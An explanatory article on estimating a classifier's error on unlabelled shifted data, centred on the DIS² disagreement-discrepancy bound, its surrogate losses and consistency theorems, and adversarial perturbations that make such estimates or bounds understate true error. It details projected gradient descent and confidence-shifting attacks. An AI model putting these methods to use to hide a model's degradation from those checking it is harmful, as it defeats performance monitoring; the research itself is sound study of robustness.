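# Adversarial manipulation of inputs to distort error estimates under distribution shift

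## What is being estimated, and what can an attacker change?

Label-free error estimation means estimating how often a trained model is wrong on new data without having the correct answers for those data. Data encountered in use usually differ from the training data, so a model's accuracy on the old data is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new. Several methods compute an estimate from the new inputs and the model's outputs on them, so anyone who can alter those inputs can distort the estimate, or make the model worse in a way that the estimate does not reflect. The main study of such tampering is *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). It attacks a method from *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) that was designed to give a reliable upper limit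 on a model's error.

### Source, target and the missing labels

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) consider a typical case from medical imaging. A model for magnetic resonance scans moves to a local hospital where the scanners follow different protocols, and the hospital may have no expert annotations to check the model's answers against. Wildlife cameras raise the same difficulty, because a classifier trained on photographs from one set of cameras has to work on photographs from another, with different backgrounds and light.

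The model is trained on labeled data from the source distribution, then used on unlabeled data from the target distribution. Experts could label a sample of target data, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is slow and prohibitively expensive, especially when the target keeps changing.

The true target error is the share of target inputs that the model misclassifies. It is the average of zero-one errors, which count each wrong prediction as one and each right prediction as zero, so 200 mistakes on 1,000 scans give an error of 20%. Computing it requires the labels for the target inputs.

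Everyone else needs an assumption, usually covariate shift, under which the inputs change from source to target but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a new hospital's scanner may produce darker images, but whether a given image shows a tumour does not depend on the hospital. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while the conditional distribution of labels p(y|x) does not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the common assumption of performance estimation methods.

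Garg and colleagues proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an analyst knows the full source distribution and the exact distribution of target inputs. This information is consistent with p(y|x) having stayed fixed. It is also consistent with label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. The same classifier would have a different error in each case, and the analyst can't determine from unlabelled data which case holds.

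Under covariate shift, reweighting the source errors can sometimes give the target error. Suppose a model errs on 5% of bright images and 20% of dark ones. Its error is then 8% on a source that is 80% bright and 17% on a target that is 80% dark. This works only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source, because otherwise there is no source error to reweight. An attacker can easily break this condition by producing images unlike any that a source scanner would record.

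### Confidence, estimates and bounds

Most practical methods begin with the model's own outputs. A neural network classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the largest of these is the model's confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted class the same but raises the confidence to 0.87. One can change without the other because the prediction depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on the differences between the logits.

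The average of a model's confidences over the target inputs can serve as an estimate of its accuracy there, without any labels. The estimate is exact if the model is calibrated, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67 times in 100. Li and colleagues describe this method and identify its main weakness, which is that modern networks are overconfident, so the raw average overestimates accuracy. The standard correction is to calibrate the model by adjusting its confidences on labelled source data until their average matches the accuracy measured there, and then to apply the same adjustment to the target. However, Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a previously unseen target.

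An error estimate, such as one minus the average confidence, should be close to the true target error but may be above or below it. An error bound should be at least as large as the true target error, and it is violated when the true error exceeds it. A bound of 100% can never be violated, but it is vacuous because it carries no information, so a useful bound must be low without being violated.

Across many shifts, the estimates that Rosenfeld and Garg examined were accurate on average but usually overestimated the model's accuracy, and the gap grew as the true accuracy fell. They therefore wanted a bound instead. To compute it, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. The bound holds with a probability that the user chooses, provided that one assumption about the critic is true.

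### Small changes, chosen by gradient

A digital image is a grid of numbers, typically from 0 for dark to 255 for bright, with three numbers at each point for red, green and blue. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image has to keep it small if the picture is to look the same. The ℓ∞ norm measures the size of a perturbation by its largest single change:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all values i in the image

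The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value this norm may take. With a budget of 4, a pixel of value 100 may end anywhere from 96 to 104, and each pixel can change independently of the others. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so the attacker has a great deal of freedom even though no single change is visible. Researchers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 4/255, the budget Marchant and colleagues used. Another limit is the attack fraction, f, the share of target inputs that the attacker may change.

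Attackers use gradients to find a harmful perturbation among the many possible ones. The gradient of a quantity shows how steeply a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower it. Zero-one error has no useful gradient because it stays constant until the predicted class changes, so attackers replace it with a smooth surrogate loss. They usually choose cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It rises as the model gets closer to a mistake and keeps rising after the prediction becomes wrong.

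The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which owes its prominence to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
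4. Bring any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. This is the projection.
5. Return to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

If the earlier pixel of value 100 has a budget of 4 and a step of 3, the first round moves it to 103. The second would move it to 106, but the projection returns it to 104. If changes to the other pixels mean that a darker value now helps the attacker, the third round moves it to 101. To lower a quantity instead of raising it, the attacker subtracts the step. The procedure pushes the inputs toward whatever the chosen loss measures, which need not be wrong predictions.

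Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns a cross-entropy loss on a fixed model and may not carry over to an attack on an estimate, where the loss has more parts. A short run can also stop too early. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack may need thousands of rounds to measure a model's robustness accurately. Running an attack can therefore prove that a weakness exists but does little to rule one out.

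Computing gradients also requires access to the model's inner workings. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system a white-box attacker, and acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption. Researchers make this assumption to test a system against the worst case.

### Two ways to separate the estimate from the error

An ordinary adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation that makes the model predict the wrong class while, in NIST's description, people still recognise the original one. The attacker aims only for the wrong prediction, and the model's confidence may rise or fall as a by-product. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) observe in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that an input that has just crossed the decision boundary between two classes may have very low confidence. An error estimate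 based on confidence would then rise along with the true error and give a warning. But an attack that keeps raising cross-entropy tends to produce a wrong prediction with high confidence, and the estimate may then fall as the true error rises.

An attacker who attacks the error estimate wants to control the gap between that estimate and the true error on the target distribution. The attacker can raise the true error while the estimate stays low, or change the estimate while leaving every prediction, and therefore the true error, unchanged.

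Invented figures for 100 target images show the difference. The estimate in each row is one minus the average confidence.

| What the attacker does | True error | Average confidence | Estimated error | Estimate minus true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.78 | 22% | +2 points |
| Pushes inputs just across the boundary | 60% | 0.45 | 55% | −5 points |
| Raises the true error and holds confidence steady | 60% | 0.78 | 22% | −38 points |
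| Keeps all predictions and raises confidence | 20% | 0.97 | 3% | −17 points |
| Keeps all predictions and lowers confidence | 20% | 0.50 | 50% | +30 points |

Marchant and colleagues chose to raise the true error. Their attacker minimises the error bound minus the true target error, and a value below zero means the bound is violated. The loss must therefore push the model away from the correct labels while keeping the critic in agreement with the model, so that the bound does not rise too.

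Galil and El-Yaniv's attack changes a model's confidence without changing its predictions. In their illustration, a classifier of cats and dogs has mistaken one dog for a cat, with low confidence. The attacker moves that image further from the decision boundary, which makes the model more confident in its mistake, and moves the correctly classified images closer to the boundary without letting any cross. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. The perturbations can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because no input has to change class. The attack can also succeed partially, since it does some harm as soon as the model is more confident in one mistake than in one correct answer.

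That attack spoils the ranking of the predictions, which matters to a user who acts only on the most confident ones. It may not move the average confidence much, because increases on some images offset decreases on others. An attacker who wants to shift the average should push all the confidences in the same direction. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) covers both directions, calling them overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts these attacks to graph data. Its objective for underconfidence attacks is to shrink the difference between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up.

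The options also differ in what the attacker must know. Deliberately raising the true error requires the correct labels or a good guess at them. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does too, because it treats correct and incorrect predictions differently. Raising every confidence requires only the model's own predictions, so the attacker needs no labels beyond those the defender has.

### The premise that the label stays the same

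Small perturbations count as covariate shift only if they leave the correct label unchanged. Marchant and colleagues assume that every possible input has a single correct label, and their attack scores each perturbed image against the original image's label. If the perturbation changes what the image shows, the model's new answer may be right but counted as wrong, which makes the "true error" too high.

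The premise can fail. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people could not correctly classify about 10% of small images that had undergone an ℓ∞ attack. Of the 2,629 images on which the attack succeeded, 727 were judged invalid because they no longer visibly showed the labelled class. The model was unusually robust, though, so an attack had to alter an image's content substantially to succeed. The models in Marchant and colleagues' attack had not been trained for robustness, and a perturbation can succeed against them without resembling another class.

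*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) documents the opposite failure, in which a change within the budget alters the label people give but not the model's output. A robust model agreed with human labellers on 60% of such images when an algorithm had made the changes, and on 12% when people had made them by hand. The true error rises even though the predictions stay the same, and the shift is no longer a covariate shift. The paper describes a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 as very small, but that is about 25 pixel levels, roughly six times the 4 levels used in the attack on the error bound. The premise that the label stays the same is reasonable for most photographs at 4 levels, but it weakens as the budget grows.

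## How does a second classifier turn unlabelled data into an error bound?

Rosenfeld and Garg named their method DIS² after the disagreement discrepancy, which compares how often two classifiers differ on target data with how often they differ on source data. Measuring it requires only the two classifiers' predictions, not labels. The derivation starts from an exact expression for the true target error and replaces its one unknown term with a number that a search can find.

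### An exact expression with one unknown term

Let h be the model and let y\* be the true labelling function, which gives every possible input its correct class. For two classifiers g and g′, let Dₛ(g, g′) be the share of source inputs on which they predict different classes, and let Dₜ(g, g′) be the same share on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(g, g′) = Dₜ(g, g′) − Dₛ(g, g′)

It can be negative, which happens when the two classifiers differ more on the source than on the target.

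A model's error is simply its rate of disagreement with y\*. Its source error, errₛ(h), is therefore Dₛ(h, y\*), and its true target error, errₜ(h), is Dₜ(h, y\*). Adding and subtracting the source error gives

errₜ(h) = errₛ(h) + Δ(h, y\*)

Suppose a model errs on 10% of source images and 25% of target images. Then Δ(h, y\*) is 15 percentage points. We can measure the 10% from labelled source data, but we cannot compute the 15-point difference without target labels.

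The expression relies on y\* being the same function on the source and target distributions, as covariate shift requires. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) derives a version for when the correct labels differ between the two. It redefines y\* as the single classifier with the lowest combined error on both distributions, and adds that error, λ, to the right-hand side. Computing λ requires target labels, so in practice *ODD* sets it to zero, which brings back the original assumption.

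### Replacing the truth with a critic

y\* is unknown, but it is fixed, and nobody chose it to make this model look bad. Rosenfeld and Garg reasoned that a deliberate search should therefore be able to find a classifier that makes the model look worse than y\* does. To find one, they train the critic, c, to maximize Δ(h, c). If the critic's labels were correct, the model's error would rise by Δ(h, c) from source to target.

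The assumption that carries the method is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's:

Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, c)

Substituting it into the exact expression gives a bound:

errₜ(h) ≤ errₛ(h) + Δ(h, c)

In the example, suppose the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source images and 28% of target images. Its discrepancy is 25 points and the bound is 35%, above the true error of 25%. A weaker critic that disagreed on 3% and 11% would give a bound of 18%, a violation because the true error is higher. The critic can be wrong about most of the images on which it disagrees with the model, since only the size of its discrepancy enters the bound.

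The weaker version of the assumption concerns the best critic in the class of classifiers being searched. Finding that critic is intractable, so Rosenfeld and Garg rely on a stronger version about the critic that training actually produces when it optimises a surrogate loss. The difference between the two versions shrinks as the samples grow and as the surrogate tracks the real count of disagreements more closely. Marchant and colleagues accordingly say that the assumption depends on how expressive the class of critics is, how good the surrogate is, and how well the optimisation works.

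The assumption also concerns one model at a time, so if it fails for some strange classifier that nobody would train, the bound for an ordinary network is unaffected.

### The finite-sample theorem

So far the rates have been averages over whole distributions. In practice an analyst has nₛ labelled source images and nₜ unlabelled target images, and measures the rates on those. The theorem adds a margin for bad luck in the sampling. If the assumption about the critic holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

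errₜ(h) ≤ êrrₛ(h) + Δ̂(h, c) + √( (nₛ + 4nₜ) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · nₛ · nₜ) )

The hats mark quantities measured on the samples. Here δ is the failure probability the user accepts, not the image perturbation from the previous section.

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to fall below its expected value when each quantity lies within a known interval. Here, the sum is the first two terms of the bound, and each image contributes to it as follows.

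- A source image counts +1 if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with the model, −1 if the model is right and the critic disagrees with it, and 0 otherwise. Divided by nₛ, this lies in an interval of width 2/nₛ.
- A target image counts 1 if the model and the critic disagree, and 0 if they agree. Divided by nₜ, this lies in an interval of width 1/nₜ.

According to Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the expected value exceeds the measured sum by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/W), where W is the sum of the squared widths. Here

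W = nₛ · (2/nₛ)² + nₜ · (1/nₜ)² = 4/nₛ + 1/nₜ

Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the last term of the theorem. The factor of 4 is there because a source image can move the sum in either direction, which doubles the width of its interval.

With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 images from each distribution, the term is √(5 × 4.605 / 20,000) = 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points, which raises the bound in the example from 35% to 38.4%. Requiring much greater certainty, with a δ of one in a million, raises the term only to 5.9 points. Having too few images can increase it far more. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested had as few as 68 target images, and the term would then be about 19 points at δ = 0.01, even with 10,000 source images.

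Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the critic is fixed before its discrepancy is measured. The analyst must therefore train the critic on one part of the data and measure its discrepancy on another. Marchant and colleagues include this split in their restatement of the theorem. Rosenfeld and Garg depart from it slightly by training many critics and keeping the one with the largest discrepancy on the held-out data, which tends to raise the bound and make it more conservative.

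The probability of 1 − δ accounts only for random sampling, not for the possibility that the assumption is false. Subtracting errₛ(h) from both sides of the bound shows that, apart from the sampling term, the bound and the assumption are the same statement. This is why the title of the 2023 paper has "almost" before "provable".

Anyone who later obtains target labels can use this equivalence to test the assumption, though the test is impossible when the bound is used, because the labels are missing then. Rosenfeld and Garg ran the test on the shifts in their benchmarks that had at least 500 target images, applying the Hoeffding argument in reverse with δ at one in a million. The assumption provably held for 55.7% of these shifts when the critic used the model's features and for 25.7% when it used the logits. The remaining shifts are undecided, because a bound that exceeds the true error by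 only a small margin is valid but fails this strict test.

### Why the critic is a linear layer

The usefulness of the bound depends largely on which critics the search covers. A search over every possible function would include y\*, so the assumption would hold automatically. But it would also find a critic that distinguishes source images from target images, agreeing with the model on the source and disagreeing on the target. Whenever source and target images look different, this critic's discrepancy would be close to 100 points and the bound would be vacuous. If the set of critics is too small, it may contain none with a discrepancy as large as that of y\*.

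Rosenfeld and Garg settled on linear critics that use the model's internal representation. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer takes weighted sums of the features to produce the logits. All these layers stay frozen. A feature critic is a new last layer trained on the features, while a logit critic is an extra linear layer trained on the logits. For a network with 512 features and 10 classes, the feature critic has 5,130 adjustable numbers and the logit critic has 110.

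Every logit critic is equivalent to some feature critic, because the logits are weighted sums of the features. The best feature critic therefore has a discrepancy at least as large as the best logit critic's, and gives a bound at least as high. This makes the bound from features safer but looser.

It isn't obvious that a linear layer can outdo the true labelling function, y\*. The argument that it can rests partly on earlier experiments in which researchers retrained only the last layer of a network and obtained high accuracy under shift. If a linear layer can come close to the correct labels, then the class of linear layers already contains a function close to y\*. Rosenfeld and Garg add a principle that resembles Ockham's razor. If every reasonably simple labelling function that fits the source labels implies that the model does well on the target, it is more likely that the model does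 well than that the true labelling function is very complex. The logits should keep most of the relevant information, because deep networks tend to learn features that vary in only a few independent directions, often not many more than the number of classes.

The class can still become too small. Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the feature critic to the directions in which the features vary most, and kept progressively fewer of them, down to 1 in 128. The bounds kept falling and eventually became invalid for a large fraction of shifts. A warning sign appeared in the critic's training. With enough directions, its agreement with the model on source data rose quickly to a maximum, but with too few it rose slowly and unevenly.

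They turned this observation into a "validity score" that needs no target labels: the highest agreement reached, divided by the sum of the starting agreement and the size of every rise and fall on the way to that maximum. A critic whose agreement goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 scores 1, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.6 and then to 0.95 scores 0.70. The score correlated roughly linearly with the margin between the bound and the true error. They describe it as the first measure they tried and far from perfect, so it is better treated as evidence that such warnings exist than as a dependable warning.

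### The older bounds based on divergence

DIS² descends from a line of theory that measures the distance between source and target by what a class of classifiers can detect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set out the two standard measures for problems with two classes. The H-divergence depends on how well some classifier in the class H can tell source inputs from target inputs. The HΔH-divergence replaces the single classifier with a pair and asks how much their rate of disagreement can change between the two distributions:

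d(S, T) = 2 · max over all pairs g, g′ in H of | Dₛ(g, g′) − Dₜ(g, g′) |

Half of this divergence is at least as large as the disagreement discrepancy of any pair in the class. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the resulting bound is

errₜ(h) ≤ errₛ(h) + ½ d̂(S, T) + 4 · √( (2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

where λ is again the combined error of the best single classifier, and v is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is: it is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with k inputs it is k + 1.

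With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is about 60 percentage points for a linear classifier on 10 input features. With 512 features it is about 400 points, which makes the bound vacuous even if the divergence is zero. The corresponding term in DIS² was 3.4 points. The older term is larger because its bound has to hold for every classifier in H at once, whereas DIS² concerns one model and one critic that is already fixed when the counting starts.

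More data would shrink the term, but the divergence itself is often close to its maximum. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with a toy problem in which a straight line must separate circles from squares, and the target points lie in a different part of the plane from the source points. Simple classifiers can perfectly distinguish source points from target points, so both divergences take their largest value and both bounds are vacuous for any model. DIS² depends on where the model's line runs. In one arrangement, no linear critic that fits the source labels can disagree with the model on more than about half of the target points, and the bound is about 50%. In another, a plausible line disagrees with the model on all of them, and the bound is rightly 100%.

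The older bound of Ben-David and colleagues has the advantage of holding for any labelling function, however adversarial, as long as λ accounts for it. DIS² is tighter partly because it excludes the most adversarial cases.

### How the bound performed in 2023

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, including photographs of objects, satellite images and tissue slides from different hospitals. They trained some models only on labelled source data and others with methods that also use unlabelled target images. Two of those methods are domain-adversarial, meaning they train the features to make source and target hard to tell apart. This directly undermines the assumption about the critic, so the results below exclude those models.

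The main competing method was average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the model's source accuracy, then uses the share of target images above that threshold as its estimate of target accuracy. Another competing method, confidence optimal transport, measures how far the model's outputs on the target are from the labels in the source. In the table, coverage is the share of cases in which the true target error did not exceed the predicted error. The last column gives the average amount by which the true error exceeded the predicted error in the remaining cases.

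| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 0.069 | 0.085 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| DIS², logit critic | 98.9% | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| DIS², logit critic, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| DIS², feature critic | 100% | 0.281 | none |

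The logit critic's coverage of 98.9% corresponds to one violation in 90 cases, about what a δ of 0.01 allows, and that violation was tiny. Its mean absolute error was 15 points, against 6.7 for average thresholded confidence, though for a bound this mostly measures how much caution it adds. In the published abstract, Rosenfeld and Garg describe their method's average accuracy as "comparable to—though not better than" that of competing estimates. Average thresholded confidence had a coverage of 30%, whereas an estimate that was too high as often as too low would have about 50%, so it tended to be too optimistic.

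In the row without the sampling term, the source error plus the critic's discrepancy fell short of the true target error in about a quarter of cases, by 7 points on average. Adding the term covered nearly all of these shortfalls. Some of them may be due to chance, because several of the target samples were small. But the term is meant to allow for unlucky samples, and if it was also compensating for weak critics, the bound would lose that protection on larger datasets, where the term shrinks.

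Rosenfeld and Garg also tested whether other estimates would do as well as DIS² with a safety margin added. They learned the margin from all the datasets but one and applied it to the one left out. When they aimed for 95% coverage, average thresholded confidence reached 94.4% with the same mean absolute error as DIS². A margin can therefore provide most of the coverage, but learning it requires labelled data from other shifts. The margin helped much less in the worst cases. Where the padded estimate was still too optimistic, it was off by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS².

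Later replications mostly agree. Mishra and Liu obtained coverage of 98.9% with logit critics and 100% with feature critics, with mean absolute errors of 0.153 and 0.284. Marchant and colleagues, who reran the original code on the same 11 datasets, also found that feature critics gave more cautious bounds than logit critics. However, they observed more violations than δ allows when δ is small, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg reported violation rates at or below δ over a range of values. The results may differ partly because the two counts include different training methods.

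Mishra and Liu also tried to tighten the bound. Where source and target inputs overlap, the critic has to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on very similar target images. They found that this conflict makes the bound higher than necessary. They therefore added a classifier that estimates how closely each target image resembles the source images, and gave disagreement on the closest matches less weight in the critic's training. The mean absolute error with logit critics fell from 0.153 to 0.119, but coverage fell to 93.4%, well below the 99% that should hold when δ is 0.01. They suspect that the added classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

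### The premise behind the assumption

These results show that the assumption usually held on benchmark shifts. The reason to expect it to hold on the next shift is the premise that neither the target distribution nor the correct labels are chosen adversarially with respect to the model. Rosenfeld and Garg argue for this premise under the heading "The true labeling function is never worst-case". If the choice were adversarial, the model's accuracy on the target would be exactly 0%, which doesn't happen in practice. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner for reasons unrelated to a particular network's mistakes, so a critic trained to contradict that network should find a larger discrepancy than the scanner produces by accident.

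An attacker who alters target images breaks the premise without changing the correct labels. Both Δ(h, y\*) and Δ(h, c) depend on the target inputs, which the attacker chooses after seeing the model. In the running example, the bound was 38.4% and the true target error was 25%. If the attacker raises the true error to 45% while the critic's discrepancy stays at 25 points, the bound remains 38.4% and is too low.

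## Does training the critic find the largest disagreement?

The bound can be too low even if nobody has tampered with the images, because training may produce a critic with a smaller discrepancy than another linear critic would have. The source error and the sampling term do not depend on the critic, so each point of discrepancy that training misses lowers the bound by one point. In the running example, a critic with a discrepancy of 8 points instead of 25 would lower the bound from 38.4% to 21.4%, below the true target error of 25%.

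A badly trained critic is hard to notice because it produces a low error bound, which makes the model look accurate. A badly trained classifier, by contrast, has a high error on held-out data. Analysts have no way to find the best critic, so they can only compare several critics with each other.

The choice of loss used to train the critic can change the bound substantially. In one case from Marchant and colleagues, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, had a true target error of 32.0% on heavily pixelated photographs. Critics trained with three different losses gave bounds of 28.1%, 47.9% and 76.9%, and the lowest was a violation because it fell below the true error. Marchant and colleagues ran each case only once and warn against reading much into any single one, but all three bounds were for the same model and photographs.

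### Three losses that reward disagreement

Training the critic requires one surrogate loss for agreement on source images and another for disagreement on target images. Researchers have settled on cross-entropy for agreement. This loss is −ln pₕ, where pₕ is the probability that the critic gives to the class predicted by the model h. The critic's logit for that class is zₕ.

To train the critic to disagree, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka reversed the sign in 2020 and minimised ln pₕ. This loss falls without limit as pₕ approaches zero, so training can keep lowering it on images where the critic already disagrees and neglect the images where it still agrees. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this loss and found that it gave much smaller discrepancies than the alternatives.

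They proposed the averaged-logit loss instead. To detect harmful shifts, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan used an even-spread loss, which is lowest when the critic divides all its probability equally among the other classes. Marchant and colleagues proposed the complement loss, which depends only on pₕ.

| Loss | Value on one target image |
|---|---|
| Averaged-logit | ln(1 + exp(zₕ − average of the other logits)) |
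| Even-spread | −(average of ln pⱼ over the other classes j) |
| Complement | −ln(1 − pₕ) |

All three losses are the same function when there are two classes, but with more classes they treat the other classes differently. In the pixelated case, the even-spread loss gave a bound of 28.1%, the averaged-logit loss gave 47.9% and the complement loss gave 76.9%.

Rosenfeld and Garg chose the averaged-logit loss for two properties. It is convex in the logits, which makes it easier to minimise. A loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, also guarantees that the critic disagrees with the model, because if they agreed, zₕ would be the largest logit and therefore at least as large as the average of the others. The complement loss has neither property. If a critic gives each of 10 classes a probability of about 0.1, with the model's class barely ahead, it still agrees with the model, yet its complement loss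 is only about 0.11.

The complement loss also predates its 2025 presentation. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, trains sets of classifiers to disagree with one another on unfamiliar data. To handle more than two classes, it groups every class except the predicted one into a single "not this class" category. If the model gives a definite class rather than probabilities, the resulting loss is exactly −ln(1 − pₕ). Rosenfeld and Garg tested this loss in 2023 in a different but algebraically equivalent form.

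### Bayes consistency

A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it also optimises the quantity it stands for, given unlimited data and a search over all possible functions. For the disagreement discrepancy, this means that for every pair of source and target distributions, any sequence of critics that brings the total surrogate loss down to its lowest possible value must also bring the true discrepancy up to its highest.

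When the search covers all functions, the critic's output can be set separately for each image. Marchant and colleagues therefore combine the source and target losses into a single loss at each image. The only property of the image that matters is its density ratio r, the source density divided by the target density.

For example, a group of similar images might make up 8% of the source and 10% of the target, so that r is 0.8. If the critic disagrees with the model on the whole group, target disagreement rises by 10 percentage points and source disagreement by 8, so the discrepancy rises by 2. If it agrees on the whole group, the discrepancy doesn't change. The critic that maximizes the discrepancy therefore disagrees with the model wherever r is below 1 and agrees wherever r is above 1.

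A surrogate loss may switch at a different ratio. We can find this ratio by comparing the gradients on zₕ at a tie, where all 10 classes have probability 0.1. Cross-entropy on the source pushes zₕ up with strength 0.9 per unit of source density, while the averaged-logit loss pushes it down with strength 0.5 per unit of target density. The upward push is stronger when 0.9r exceeds 0.5, that is, when r is above 0.56. Under the even-spread loss, the downward push is only 0.1, so the switch comes at 0.11.

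For K classes, the switching points are K/(2K − 2) for the averaged-logit loss and 1/(K − 1) for the even-spread loss. When the ratio is between the switching point and 1, the best critic disagrees with the model, but the critic that minimises the loss agrees with it. At a ratio of 0.8 with 10 classes, the averaged-logit loss is lowest when the critic gives the model's class a probability of 0.18 and every other class 0.09. The even-spread loss is lowest when these probabilities are 0.44 and 0.06. Both critics agree with the model and miss the 2 points.

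Theorem 4 of Marchant and colleagues generalizes this to images whose density ratio lies inside the problematic range by some margin. On those images, a critic can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss while its true discrepancy stays below the maximum by an amount that does not shrink to zero. Neither loss is therefore Bayes consistent with more than two classes.

The theorem's conclusion is right, but its formula overstates the shortfall because it leaves out how common the affected images are. For the group above, with a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a shortfall of at least 21 points under the averaged-logit loss, but the critic can lose at most 2. Proving inconsistency requires only a shortfall above zero, which the direct calculation shows. The true shortfall is the group's share of the target minus its share of the source. It disappears when source and target images do not overlap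 at all, because r is then zero on every target image and all the losses favour disagreement.

The inconsistency also depends on the weights of the two losses. Rosenfeld and Garg's definition divides the averaged-logit loss by ln 2, a factor that Marchant and colleagues omit. Keeping that factor alongside ordinary cross-entropy would move the switching point for 10 classes from 0.56 to 0.80. Multiplying the averaged-logit loss by 2(K − 1)/K (1.8 for 10 classes), or the even-spread loss by K − 1 (9 for 10 classes), moves the switching point to exactly 1. When the even-spread loss has a weight of K − 1, the minimising critic gives equal probability to all the other classes and r times as much to the model's class, so it agrees exactly when r is above 1. With these weights, both older losses are consistent for the error bound, at least in this idealised setting.

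### Is the complement loss consistent?

Marchant and colleagues designed the complement loss to remove the mismatch without any reweighting. At a density ratio of r, the combined loss is lowest when

pₕ = r / (1 + r)

This is below one half exactly when r is below 1, which looks like the right switching point. Theorem 6 accordingly states that, for any number of classes, the gap between a critic's discrepancy and the maximum must vanish as the gap in surrogate loss vanishes.

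A class can have the largest probability without having more than half. With three classes and a ratio of 0.8, a critic that minimises the loss gives the model's class a probability of 0.44, but the loss does not depend on how it divides the remaining 0.56 between the other two classes. If it gives them 0.28 each, the model's class still has the largest probability, so the critic agrees with the model. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.06, the critic disagrees. Both critics reach the lowest possible loss, but only the second has the largest possible discrepancy.

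This counterexample shows that Theorem 6 is false as stated for three or more classes. The error comes from Lemma 19, which is meant to show that any critic making the wrong choice has a surrogate loss clearly above the minimum. When a critic should disagree with the model, it makes the wrong choice if it gives the model's class the largest probability. The proof only considers critics that give that class a probability above one half, so it misses critics such as the one with probabilities 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28.

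The gap in the proof covers ratios from 1/(K − 1) to 1. The unweighted even-spread loss is inconsistent over the same range, because dividing the remaining probability evenly minimises both losses. In this range, the even-spread loss forces the critic to agree, while the complement loss allows agreement but does not require it. Under the complement loss, the critic disagrees if one rival class takes more than a fraction r of the remaining probability, which means more than 80% at a ratio of 0.8 and more than 95% at 0.95.

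The theorem holds for two classes. It would also hold for more if the analyst counted the critic as disagreeing whenever pₕ is below one half, regardless of which class has the largest probability. This is equivalent to using a slightly different critic that predicts the most probable other class in those cases, and the finite-sample bound applies to that critic too. The experiments instead took the class with the largest logit as the critic's prediction. Marchant and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract still describes their surrogate as "provably consistent", and the conference listing carries no correction.

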